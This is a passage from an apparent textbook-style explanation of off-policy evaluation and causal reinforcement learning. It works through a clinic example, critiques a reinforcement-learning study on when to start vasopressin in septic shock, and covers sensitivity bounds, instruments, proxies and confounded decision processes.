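V(π) = Σ P(x₁) π₁(a₁|x₁) P(x₂|x₁, a₁) π₂(a₂|x₁, a₁, x₂) E[R | x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂].

The analyst replaces both policy kernels and keeps the other kernels. In the clinic, 300 of the 500 patients with early treatment became mild, so the value of always treating is 0.6 × 27/30 + 0.4 × 90/180 = 0.74. The formula also covers policies whose later decisions depend on earlier results. For example, treating early and then again only if the patient is still severe has a value of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

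The g-formula is still valid when frailty is unrecorded, as long as frailty affects only severity and recovery. If the doctors also noticed frailty and acted on it, the step-two condition would fail. We discuss this problem in the next section.

Counting works here because there are only eight groups. With two severity levels and two actions at each of twenty steps, there are about a trillion possible histories, so analysts fit a model for each variable given the past, simulate patients forward under the target policy, and average their outcomes. *gfoRmula* describes an R package for this approach. A mistake in the model of severity at an early step changes every later step of the simulation.

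### Weighting whole trajectories

Importance weighting needs no model of how patients' conditions develop. The weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights for its decisions:

w = Πₜ π(Aₜ|Hₜ) / π₀(Aₜ|Hₜ),

where Hₜ is everything recorded before decision t. For always treating, the coin toss contributes a factor of 2, and late treatment contributes 10 for a mild patient and 1.11 for a severe one. The 27 recoveries among mild patients with both treatments count 20 times each, and the 90 among severe patients count 2.22 times. They add up to 740, and 740/1,000 = 0.74.

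If some outcomes occur before the last decision, an analyst can use *per-decision weighting*, in which each outcome gets only the weights of the decisions made before it. Suppose she wants to know what fraction of patients would be mild at step two under always treating, which late treatment can't affect. Trajectory weights use only the 30 mild patients who had both early and late treatment, counting each 20 times, while per-decision weights use all 300 mild patients who had early treatment, counting each twice. Both give 0.6, but the variance per record is 11.64 with trajectory weights and 0.84 with per-decision weights. When the only outcome comes at the end, as recovery does, the two methods are identical.

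Neither method works well for long sequences. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no decisions, the logging policy tosses a fair coin for each, and the target policy always makes one particular choice. A trajectory matches the target policy throughout with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, and each matching trajectory has a weight of about a million. A file of a million trajectories has a 39% chance of containing no match, which makes the estimate zero. If there is a single match, self-normalised weighting returns that patient's outcome.

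The average squared weight for a sequence of decisions is roughly the product of the averages at each step. If the target policy treats with probability 0.66 and the logged policy treated with probability 0.5, the average is about 1.1 at each step and roughly 100,000 after 120 hourly decisions. Modest differences between the policies therefore become a serious problem over a few days in intensive care. The same multiplication affects language models, which a later section discusses.

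Analysts measure how much precision weighting loses by the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of unweighted records that would give the same precision. In a comparison of treatment policies for sepsis, *Smart Imitator* reports an effective sample size of 37,915 for the clinicians' own policy and between 80 and 1,266 for the learned policies. The policy with an effective sample size of 80 had the highest estimated reward among those learned by the five existing methods tested.

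### Avoiding the long product

*State-visitation weighting* replaces the product with a single ratio. The analyst calculates how often each combination of context and action would occur at a given step under the target policy, and divides by how often it occurs in the log. If every patient were always treated, 60% would be mild and get late treatment. In the log, 40 of 1,000 patients are mild and get late treatment, so each gets a weight of 0.6/0.04 = 15. Severe patients who get late treatment would make up 40% under the target policy and are 54% of the log, so each gets a weight of 0.4/0.54 ≈ 0.74. The log has 36 recoveries in the mild group and 270 in the severe group, so the weighted total is 36 × 15 + 270 × 0.74 ≈ 740, as before.

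This method uses patients who had no early treatment, because they reached the same state by another route. The gain is small over two steps but large over twenty. Suppose 80% of patients would be in the mild state at step twenty under the target policy, compared with 50% in data where a coin toss decided each action. A patient in the mild state who got the target action then has a weight of 0.8/(0.5 × 0.5) = 3.2, instead of about a million.

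But the method assumes a Markov decision process, in which, as Bareinboim and colleagues describe it, a finite set of state variables summarises everything relevant in past treatments and contexts. Unrecorded frailty violates this Markov assumption. The patients whose illness became mild without early treatment are all robust, while a quarter of those whose illness became mild with it are frail, so pooling them would overstate the value of always treating. The analyst must also estimate the visitation frequencies, usually with a model when there are many states.

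*Fitted value functions* work backwards from the last decision:

1. Predict the final outcome from the context and action at the last step. For late treatment, this gives 0.9 for mild patients and 0.5 for severe ones.
2. Give every patient the prediction for the action the target policy would take from her step-two context. Under always treating, mild patients get 0.9 and severe ones 0.5, whatever their doctors did.
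3. Predict these numbers from the context and action one step earlier. Patients with early treatment average 0.74 and the others 0.58.

With longer trajectories, the analyst repeats the last two steps until she reaches the first decision. This method doesn't multiply weights across decisions, but its regression errors add up. If each of twenty regressions overshoots by 0.01, the final estimate is 0.2 too high. The models must also be flexible enough to fit the predictions passed back at every stage, a condition called Bellman completeness. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that analysts can rarely check this condition.

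A *sequential doubly robust* estimator corrects the value functions with weighted records. For two steps, each patient contributes

v̂₁ + ρ₁(v̂₂ − q̂₁) + ρ₁ρ₂(R − q̂₂).

Here ρₜ is the weight for decision t, q̂ₜ is the predicted result of taking the logged action and then following the target policy, and v̂ₜ is the predicted result of following the target policy from step t on. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for every treated patient. The middle term is then zero. Among mild patients who received both treatments, the model predicts 15 recoveries, but 27 occurred. Among severe patients who received both, it correctly predicts 90. The correction is 12 × 20/1,000 = 0.24, which raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.74.

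The basic doubly robust estimate is correct in large samples if either all the propensities or all the value models are correct. If the analyst fits each earlier value model to the corrected outcomes from the following step, she needs only the propensity or the value model to be correct at each step. Both versions still multiply the model's errors and the randomness of the outcomes by products of weights, so the variance can still be high over long horizons. Under the Markov assumption, she can replace these products with state-visitation weights.

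| Method, for always treating | Variance per record | Standard error, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory weighting | 10.70 | 0.033 |
| State-visitation weighting, exact weights | 7.70 | 0.028 |
| Doubly robust, correct value models | 1.38 | 0.012 |
| The same with state-visitation weights | 0.96 | 0.010 |
| Fitted value functions by counting (approximate) | 0.96 | 0.010 |
| Running the policy on new patients | 0.19 | 0.004 |

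Fitted value functions do well in this table because severity is all that matters and a model fitted by counting can't misfit when there are only two states. With dozens of measurements per patient, neither condition is likely to hold exactly, and the table doesn't measure the resulting bias.

### Learning a policy from fixed records

To find a good policy instead of evaluating a given one, a learner can use the same backward procedure but assume the highest-valued action at each step. Learning from a fixed set of records is called *offline reinforcement learning*. When it fails, the cause is typically actions that the records rarely or never contain.

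Suppose the clinic's file also lists three severe patients who got a second drug at step two, and all three recovered. If the second drug works no better than the usual treatment, all three would still recover by chance one time in eight. The learner estimates the drug's recovery rate at 1.0, so being severe looks better than being mild, where the recovery rate is at most 0.9. Working backwards, the learner estimates the value of early treatment at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.94 and of no early treatment at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.98. It therefore recommends withholding early treatment, which leaves more patients severe. The true value of this policy is 0.58, compared with 0.74 for always treating.

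Maximisation tends to select overestimates, as with the winning policies in the previous section, but here the backward procedure also carries the error into earlier decisions. If the data contain no records of an action, its estimated value is the model's extrapolation, which may be far too high. A learner that could act would try the second drug, observe that patients didn't recover and lower its estimate, but a learner limited to a fixed dataset can't make that correction.

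The simplest remedy is to forbid actions with few examples in the log. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which learned herbal prescriptions from past cases, recommended only treatment intensities that doctors had used, because the estimated values of other intensities would have rested on prediction alone.

Another remedy is to penalise noisy values, as with the policy scores in the previous section. For example, we can subtract 1/√n from the value of an action with n records in that context. The second drug's value then drops to 1.0 − 0.58 = 0.42, while the value of the usual treatment for severe patients, with 540 records, drops only from 0.50 to 0.46. The learner now chooses the usual treatment for severe patients and recommends early treatment. But only 40 mild patients got late treatment, so the value of treating them late falls from 0.90 to 0.742, just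 below the 0.747 for leaving them untreated. The learned policy therefore treats early and then treats only patients who are still severe. Pessimism avoids the disastrous policy, but the learned policy's true value is 0.68, which is 0.06 below that of the best policy.

*Conservative Q-learning* builds the pessimism into the fitting of the value function Q. Besides the usual prediction error, the learner minimises

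α [ log Σₐ exp Q(x, a) − Q(x, a_logged) ],

averaged over the records. The first part pushes down the values of all actions, especially the highest, and the second pushes up the value of the action the doctors took. A larger α keeps the learned policy closer to theirs. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used this method with one decision per day.

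Pessimistic methods still need the log to cover the states that the target policy would visit. Steier's survey describes guarantees for these methods in which the number of records needed grows with a *concentrability coefficient*, a measure of how poorly the log covers those states. When the coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve on the old policy without further assumptions.

### When to start vasopressin in septic shock

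Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. In septic shock, its most dangerous form, doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to work out when to add vasopressin. They derived a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on 628 other patients there and 10,217 at 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

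They divided each stay into hourly steps, up to 120, and treated each step as a decision about whether to start vasopressin. The context included 14 measurements that changed over time. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate (a sign of poor circulation), organ failure and norepinephrine dose.

In the outside hospitals, the rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose (a median of 0.20 versus 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). Using self-normalised weighting, the rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis that used weights to adjust for confounders that change over time, patients whose care matched the rule in a given hour had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval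 0.73 to 0.91).

The finding held across several hospital systems, so a fluke in one database would not explain it. But it depends on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or with equal weight on each part of the reward. Reducing the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). For the held-out California patients, the interval for the gain in reward ran from −48 to 129.

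Agreement between the rule and the doctors was also limited. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and whose doctors gave it at some point, only 338 got it in the hour the rule recommended. Strict trajectory weighting for a fixed rule can use only patients whose treatment matched the rule throughout. An effective sample size would therefore help readers judge the result, but the main article doesn't give one.

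Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, praise the outside validation and the range of checks but criticise the design. The 14 current measurements leave out recent trends and earlier treatment decisions, so the model may treat patients who need different care as if they were alike. The reward subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so 21 reductions over many hours would outweigh a death, ignoring discounting. Murray and colleagues also think that the simple rules used for comparison start vasopressin too late to be a fair test, and suggest thresholds such as a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 instead of 0.7.

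Hidden confounding is the most serious worry. The data don't include when patients got the right antibiotics or when doctors brought the source of infection under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded variable could explain the whole association if it were linked to both following the rule and dying by a factor of 1.46 each. They acknowledge that early vasopressin may reflect closer attention from staff, and a team that watches a patient closely probably does other things sooner too. One of their checks found no link between following the rule and whether death fell in an odd or even time block. Late antibiotics wouldn't affect that, so the check could hardly have detected this kind of confounding.

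Randomised trials give further reason for caution. Murray and colleagues cite pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs with a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). Those trials didn't test this rule, and a relative risk isn't directly comparable with an hourly odds ratio, so starting the drug at a better time could still help more. But following the rule was also associated with less than half the odds of needing a kidney machine. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier trials found little improvement in kidney problems, so an effect that large looks at least partly like confounding.

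Sensitivity to step length is a wider problem in this research. Sun, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that one- and two-hour steps gave better overall results on sepsis data than the conventional four hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used simulated patients to test policies under conditions that would be unsafe to test in a hospital. Policies trained on evenly spaced decisions adapted poorly when the real intervals varied, and standard evaluation on similarly spaced records failed to detect the problem. An hourly evaluation of an hourly vasopressin rule could miss the same weakness. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. Their results are a good reason to run a trial, but they don't justify giving vasopressin to 87% of patients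 yet.

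## When the earlier policy used information nobody recorded

Suppose again that nobody at the clinic recorded severity, so the file contains only treatment and recovery. No estimator can find the true effect of +0.20 from this file, because a clinic where treatment does harm could have produced the same one. The analyst can still work out which effects are consistent with the file, and narrow that range by making more assumptions or by finding other columns that carry indirect information about severity.

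### What the file allows with no further assumptions

The doctors treated 500 of the 1,000 patients, and 270 of those recovered. If the clinic treated everyone, these 500 would fare as before. The other 500 went untreated, so their recovery rate with treatment, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. The value of treating everyone is 0.27 + 0.5q, which lies between 0.27 and 0.77. Of the untreated patients, 370 recovered, so by the same reasoning the value of treating no one lies between 0.37 and 0.87. The effect of treatment therefore lies between 0.27 − 0.87 = −0.60 and 0.77 − 0.37 = +0.40.

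These are Manski bounds, which we used earlier for actions the doctors never took. With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, the range for the effect is always 1 wide, because each record contains only one of the patient's two potential outcomes. The range also always includes zero, so we can't tell from such data alone whether a treatment helps or harms.

The file can still show that a claim is false. If a simulator predicts that 85% of patients would recover if everyone got treatment, the prediction is wrong, because at most 77% could recover. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2025) develops ranges for sequences of decisions that hold under any amount of hidden confounding. Taufiq uses them to find where a "digital twin", a simulation of a real system such as a patient's body, must be wrong.

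A modest assumption about the doctors narrows the range of possible effects. Suppose they treat sicker patients, so that if both groups had received the same action, whether treatment or no treatment, the treated group would have recovered no more often than the untreated group. The recovery rate would then be at least 0.54 if everyone were treated and at most 0.74 if no one were, so the effect lies between −0.20 and +0.40. The raw difference between the groups, which looked like an estimate of the effect, is the lowest value the effect could have under this assumption.

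### Limiting the strength of the hidden cause

*Sensitivity analysis* allows for hidden confounding but limits how strong it can be. In a common version, the analyst picks a factor Γ and assumes that learning the hidden cause u would change a patient's odds of treatment by at most that factor:

1/Γ ≤ odds(treated | x, u) / odds(treated | x) ≤ Γ.

A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) explains that when Γ = 1, the logging policy does not depend on the hidden cause.

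The doctors treated half the patients, so the overall odds of treatment are 1. With Γ = 2, the odds for any one patient lie between 1/2 and 2, her propensity lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and the importance weight of a treated patient lies between 1.5 and 3. The analyst doesn't know which patients have which weights, so she finds the highest and lowest self-normalised estimates that these weights allow. Giving a weight of 3 to the 270 treated patients who recovered and 1.5 to the 230 who didn't gives the highest estimate, 810/1,155 = 0.70. Swapping the weights gives the lowest, 0.37.

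| Limit on Γ | Treating everyone | Treating no one | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.74 | −0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 to 0.64 | 0.65 to 0.81 | −0.37 to −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.37 to 0.70 | 0.59 to 0.85 | −0.48 to +0.11 |
| No limit | 0.27 to 0.77 | 0.37 to 0.87 | −0.60 to +0.40 |

With a limit of 1.5, the analyst would conclude that treatment harms patients. With a limit of 2, she would be unsure whether it helps or harms, but the true effect of +0.20 would still be outside her range. The real factor is 9, because the odds of treatment are 9 for severe patients and 1/9 for mild ones.

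Self-normalised weights also ignore the fact that the true weights of treated patients must average 2, since those 500 patients represent all 1,000. Imposing this condition narrows the range for Γ = 2 to about −0.40 to +0.05. For Γ = 9, the range becomes −0.56 to +0.33, which includes the true effect. Without this condition, it would be wider than the range with no assumptions.

Γ can't be estimated from the file, so the analyst has to argue for a value, perhaps by comparing the hidden cause with a recorded one. In the earlier example with two sessions, the doctors treated 130 of 500 morning patients and 370 of 500 evening patients, so leaving out the session column shifts the odds of treatment by a factor of 370/130 = 2.85. If she assumes that the hidden cause matters no more than the session, she'll set Γ at 2.85, which is less than a third of the real value. This is too low because the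 doctors cared about severity, which is only loosely related to the session. Such a benchmark is least reliable when doctors rely on impressions that are hard to record.

Asking the doctors may work better. If they say they treat about nine in ten of the patients who look very ill and one in ten of the others, Γ should be about 9. The analyst can also report how large Γ must be to overturn her conclusion. Here the self-normalised range first reaches zero at Γ = 1.56, and any doctor at this clinic could tell her that the true Γ is larger. Kalimouttou and colleagues' figure of 1.46 for the vasopressin rule serves the same purpose, although they measured the strength of the hidden cause differently.

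### Instruments

An *instrument*, in Rawat's definition, changes the treatment without directly changing the outcome. With Z for the instrument and U for the hidden cause, the diagram is

Z → A → R, with U → A and U → R, and no link between Z and U.

Suppose a rota assigns each patient at random to one of two doctors. A keen doctor treats 20% of mild patients and all severe ones. A cautious doctor treats no mild patients and 80% of severe ones. Together they produce the clinic's usual file. The keen doctor treats 60% of patients and 66% recover, while the cautious one treats 40% and 62% recover. The instrument formula divides the difference in recovery by the difference in treatment:

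(E[R|Z=1] − E[R|Z=0]) / (E[A|Z=1] − E[A|Z=0]) = (0.66 − 0.62) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.20.

Because the rota gives both doctors equally ill patients on average, we can attribute the four extra recoveries per hundred patients to the twenty extra treatments without knowing which patients were severely ill.

If the keen doctor treats everyone whom the cautious one would treat, the formula gives the average effect for patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see. Here this equals the effect for all patients, because the keen doctor treats an extra 20% of both groups. If the doctors disagreed only about mild patients, the formula would give 0.10, which is the effect for mild patients only. An analyst unwilling to extend the result to other patients can still use the rota to narrow the no-assumption range from [−0.60, +0.40] to [−0.48, +0.32].

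She can't test whether the doctor affects recovery only through the treatment. If the keen doctor also gave better aftercare that added 0.02 to every patient's chance of recovery, the estimate would rise from 0.20 to 0.30, because the formula divides the error by 0.20. The instrument must also be unrelated to the hidden cause. Evening patients are sicker, so the session isn't a valid instrument. Using it as one gives an effect of −0.425, and she couldn't tell from the file that this is wrong.

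### Front-door adjustment

*Front-door adjustment* uses a recorded step M through which the treatment works:

The action A affects the outcome R only through an intermediate variable M. The unrecorded information U affects both A and R but does not directly affect M.

Suppose the drug works only by suppressing an enzyme. A blood test finds low enzyme levels in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones, however ill they are. The file then shows these recovery rates:

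| | Enzyme low | Enzyme high |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Untreated | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The formula is

P(r | do(a)) = Σₘ P(m|a) Σₐ′ P(a′) P(r | a′, m).

The inner sum averages each column over treated and untreated patients. Each group contains half the patients, so the average recovery rate is 0.80 with low enzyme levels and 0.40 with high ones. Among patients who got the same treatment, enzyme level is unrelated to severity, so comparing the two columns shows the enzyme's effect. Averaging over both rows restores the clinic's usual mix of mild and severe patients. The outer sum then applies the drug's effect on the enzyme. Treating everyone has a value of 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70, and treating no one has a value of 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50.

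We can't confirm from the file that the drug works only through the enzyme. If it also lowers fever, the formula leaves out that part of the benefit. We also can't confirm that severity has no effect on the enzyme, which would be a bold assumption for most blood tests.

### Proxies for the hidden cause

A *proxy* is an imperfect record of the hidden cause. Adjusting for one as if it were the cause itself leaves some confounding behind, but two proxies of the right kind can remove it. The diagram is

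U → Z, U → W, U → A, U → R and A → R.

Z must carry no information about recovery once we know severity and treatment. W must carry no information about Z or the treatment once we know severity. The session can serve as Z because the doctors and the treatment are the same in both sessions. W can be whether a patient arrives by ambulance, if we suppose that 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones do and that the doctors don't take this into account.

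The analyst looks for a *bridge function* h(w, a) that satisfies

E[R | a, z] = Σ_w h(w, a) P(w | a, z) for every z,

and then calculates E[R(a)] = Σ_w h(w, a) P(w).

In the morning, 80 of the 130 treated patients came by ambulance and 81 recovered. In the evening, 290 of the 370 treated patients came by ambulance and 189 recovered. Writing h₁ for patients who came by ambulance and h₀ for the others, she gets

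80h₁ + 50h₀ = 81,

290h₁ + 80h₀ = 189.

The solution is h₁ = 0.367 and h₀ = 1.033. These are scores that average to the correct recovery rate at each level of severity. For mild patients, the average is 0.2 × 0.367 + 0.8 × 1.033 = 0.9. A score can exceed 1 because it is not itself a recovery rate. Half of all patients come by ambulance, so treating everyone has a value of 0.5 × 0.367 + 0.5 × 1.033 = 0.70. For untreated patients, the scores are 0 and 1, so treating no one has a value of 0.50.

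The untestable assumption is that the proxies relate to treatment and recovery only in the ways the diagram allows. If worse evening staff lower the recovery rate of treated evening patients by 0.05, the true value of treating everyone falls to 0.675, but the method gives 0.73. The proxies must also be detailed enough, since two yes-or-no proxies can't separate three levels of severity.

### When the hidden cause persists

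When decisions are repeated, a small amount of hidden confounding can make the records almost useless. Suppose half the patients are frail, but the records don't show which ones. At each step, doctors treat frail patients with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. After one step, 60% of treated patients are frail. Among patients treated five times in a row, 88% are frail, and among those treated ten times in a row, 98% are. The records of patients who were always treated therefore provide little evidence about how constant treatment would affect patients who aren't frail.

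Sensitivity ranges widen for the same reason. The factor of 1.5 at each decision compounds to 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 over ten decisions. If half of the patients who always got treatment recovered, the self-normalised range for always treating is 40% to 60% after one decision and 2% to 98% after ten. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) concludes that almost any evaluation is open to question when hidden causes can affect every decision, and it develops ranges for the case where they affect only one.

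Many researchers assume that hidden causes are *memoryless*, which usually means that a new one appears at each step, independent of earlier ones. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* gives the example of an accident during treatment, and contrasts it with a "global" confounder that stays the same throughout. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the word more broadly, allowing a fixed trait, such as a patient's other illnesses, but ruling out hidden causes that past actions influence.

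The assumption is convenient but often false. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, thinks it might be reasonable for earthquakes in oil fields. He writes that in medicine the hidden variables of interest almost always persist, and that existing methods then give extremely wide ranges.

### The confounded decision process

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build the memoryless assumption into a *confounded Markov decision process*. The environment draws a new hidden cause at each step. The earlier policy chose an action based on both the context and the hidden cause, and the hidden cause also affects the reward and the next context. The learner sees everything except the hidden cause. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, contrast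 this with ordinary partial observability, where an agent also lacks information but, unlike in a confounded process, an action has the same consequences whether someone observes it or imposes it.

The *causal Bellman equation* extends the no-assumption range to this process. It gives a lower limit Q for the value of taking action a in context x and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(x, a) = π₀(a|x) [ r̃(x, a) + γ E maxₐ′ Q(X′, a′) ] + (1 − π₀(a|x)) [ r_min + γ minₓ′ maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′) ].

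Here r̃ is the recorded average reward, X′ is the next context in the records, r_min is the lowest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. The learner uses the records for the share of cases in which the old policy took action a, and assumes the worst reward and the worst next context for the rest. When γ = 0, only the current decision counts, and the lower limit for treating everyone at the clinic is 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.27, the same as before.

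The memoryless assumption narrows the range of possible rewards considerably. Suppose there is only one context, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the old policy took each of two actions half the time, and the recorded average reward is always 0.8. If the hidden cause is new each time, taking the same action at every step earns between 0.4 and 0.9 per step, or between 4 and 9 over ten steps. If the hidden cause may persist, each step's recorded reward is informative only for people who have had that action at every step so far. Their number halves with each step, so the range over ten steps widens to between 0.8 and 9.8.

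Li and colleagues tested a causal learner based on this equation on 12 Atari games. A skilled program played with the full screen in view, and the learner trained on that play with part of the screen masked. In the tennis-like game Pong, the mask hid the opponent. The skilled program hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better in the records than they were. The causal learner still scored 21.0 at Pong, compared with 20.8 for the skilled program and −20.8 for a standard learner trained on the same kind of data. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the skilled program, the causal learner averaged 1.04 over the 12 games and the standard learner averaged 0.10.

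The theory may explain less of these results than it appears to. Pong breaks the memoryless assumption that the guarantee needs, because an opponent's paddle doesn't jump to a random place at every frame. The main comparison also includes no pessimistic method such as conservative Q-learning, so part of the gain could come from ordinary caution about actions the skilled program rarely took. A learner that played the masked games itself began to improve after about three million steps, but the comparison stopped at one million. Li and colleagues argue that the same confounding affects robots trained on internet videos and language models trained on human preferences, but they tested neither.

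*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the upper limit instead, on simulated robots. The learner practises in the simulator and gets a bonus for moving towards contexts whose upper limit is high. The form of the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, so a bad limit can waste practice time but can't make a worse policy optimal. In 18 tests, each with some sensor readings hidden, the learner's median score was 1.09 times that of one without the bonus. One of the largest gains, from 1,450 to 2,762, came when the thigh angle of a one-legged hopping robot was hidden. The bonus didn't help when all the hopper's joint angles were hidden, and in one test with a four-legged robot it lowered the score from 3,750 to 2,963. To handle continuous movements, Juliani and colleagues approximate several parts of the equation, so their proof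 doesn't strictly cover the limit they compute.

Other work adapts the three methods above to sequences. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) derives a Bellman equation that uses an instrument at each step, and again assumes memoryless hidden causes. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a confounded process with recorded mediators, which is related to front-door adjustment. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends proxies to sequences and notes that identification is impossible in general without extra assumptions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses proxies to recover the reward term of the Bellman equation. In a sequence, each method needs its untestable assumption to hold at every step.

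### Moving to a new population

Proxies can also help when the new policy will be applied to different patients. Suppose a second hospital gives no treatment yet, four in five of its patients are severe, and nobody there records severity either. If ambulance use and recovery depend on severity as they do at the clinic, 68% of the new patients will arrive by ambulance, and the analyst can apply the clinic's bridge function to that share. The value of treating everyone is then 0.68 × 0.367 + 0.32 × 1.033 = 0.58, which matches the true value, and the value of treating no one is 0.32.

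*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* develops this idea for several source populations, none of which may be enough alone. The analyst marks on the causal graph every mechanism that might differ between a source and the new population. A result carries over if those differences do not affect the outcome once the action is imposed and certain recorded variables are held fixed. The method then combines instruments, proxies and similar variables from the different sources, computes a set of plausible answers and picks the policy with the best worst case over that set. For single decisions with simple models, the bound on its shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records. The version for sequences of decisions assumes linear models and normally distributed changes from one state to the next. The paper's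 numerical experiments support the method, but the analyst still has to know which mechanisms differ, and may not be able to learn this from the records.

### Acting on the worst end of a range

If the assumptions leave only a range of possible values for each policy, a cautious manager can choose the policy whose range has the highest lower end. Li and colleagues argue formally that a policy chosen for the worst environment that fits the records will do at least as well in the real one, so the manager has a guaranteed minimum. This matters when mistakes are irreversible. When the records cover the new policy poorly, Steier similarly recommends that analysts report intervals and delay deployment until they have more data.

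Without further assumptions, this rule never recommends a change. The lower end for treating everyone includes only the recoveries that already occur among treated patients, so it can't exceed the clinic's known recovery rate of 0.64. The same limit applies to any other policy. If the manager had to choose between treating everyone and treating no one, the rule would select treating no one, because its lower end is 0.37, compared with 0.27 for treating everyone. That choice would lose 20 recoveries per hundred patients. Adding the assumption that doctors treat sicker patients reverses the choice, because it raises the lower end for treating everyone to 0.54. The assumptions behind the range therefore deserve more scrutiny than the rule for acting on it.

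Another rule is to pick the choice whose largest possible loss, compared with the best alternative, is smallest. With no further assumptions, that loss is 0.60 for treating everyone, 0.40 for treating no one and 0.23 for keeping present practice. A clinic following this rule would also keep present practice, although it would do better to treat everyone.

The upper ends can show where an experiment might be useful. Bareinboim and colleagues describe methods that start from confounded records and then run live trials. They also study policies that take an agent's intended action into account. At the clinic, doctors could write down what they would have done before a coin flip determines the treatment. Their intention reflects some of the unrecorded information about severity, since treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.28 among patients they would have treated and by 0.12 among the others.

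Such a trial with 200 patients would estimate the average effect with a standard error of about 0.07. About eight fewer patients would recover than under ordinary practice, but the trial would provide more information about that effect than a million more records that don't include severity.

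## When the learner's own earlier actions are the training data

The hidden causes in the previous section were things the doctors knew and the analyst didn't. An agent that learns from its own past actions seems to avoid this problem, because it must have observed anything that influenced its choices. Schulte and Poupart (2024) formalize this idea as a theorem in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. The theorem is correct, but it is easy to build a learner that trains on its own experience and still makes confounded predictions.

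### Why an agent's own experience can be enough

In *online* learning, an agent acts, observes the result and uses it to improve its policy. Schulte and Poupart start from the fact that a reward comes after the action, so it can't have caused the action. Any association between the two that isn't the action's effect must therefore come from something earlier that influenced both. Because the agent chose the action itself, it has access to everything that influenced the choice and can adjust for all of it.

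The condition they need is *observation-equivalence*, which holds when the learner sees everything that the logging policy used to choose its actions. Formally, the logging policy and the policy that the learner is working out must take the same variables as input. Write o for those variables, including any memory of earlier ones, and z for everything else that affects the reward. Because the logging policy used only o, the action gives no further information about z, so P(z|o, a) = P(z|o). It follows that

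P(r|o, a) = Σ_z P(z|o, a) P(r|o, z, a) = Σ_z P(z|o) P(r|o, z, a) = P(r|o, do(a)).

The rewards that followed an action in a given situation show what the agent would get by choosing that action there. Schulte and Poupart prove this first for rewards and next states, then for long-run values, which depend only on those two. The agent doesn't need to know the causal graph.

In the paper's sports example, a player near the goal shoots only if she is fit, and she scores only if she is fit and the goalkeeper isn't. Each of them is fit half the time. A coach who can't tell who is fit sees that half of all shots go in. If he orders every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter will score, because the order also applies to unfit players, who never score. The player herself knows whether she is fit. When she is, her next shot has a one-in-two chance of going in, the same rate as her past shots.

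The argument also applies to an agent that trains on stored experience after its policy has changed, since its earlier policies used the same observations. It applies as well to a Go program that learns from human games, because everyone can see the whole board. It doesn't apply to hindsight questions, such as whether a shot would have gone in when the player passed instead and the attack failed.

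The order of events helps only if the records preserve it. A car's own brake light comes on because the driver brakes. If a coarse log puts both in the same time step, the light looks like part of the context, and a learner that adjusts for it is adjusting for an effect of the action.

### A model that leaves out the bear

Many agents learn a model of their surroundings and use it to plan. When the observations are images, predicting every future image is slow and difficult, so designers often use a *partial model*, which takes in and predicts only some of what the agent observes. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) show in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* that the observations left out of such a model can confound its predictions, even though the agent itself saw them.

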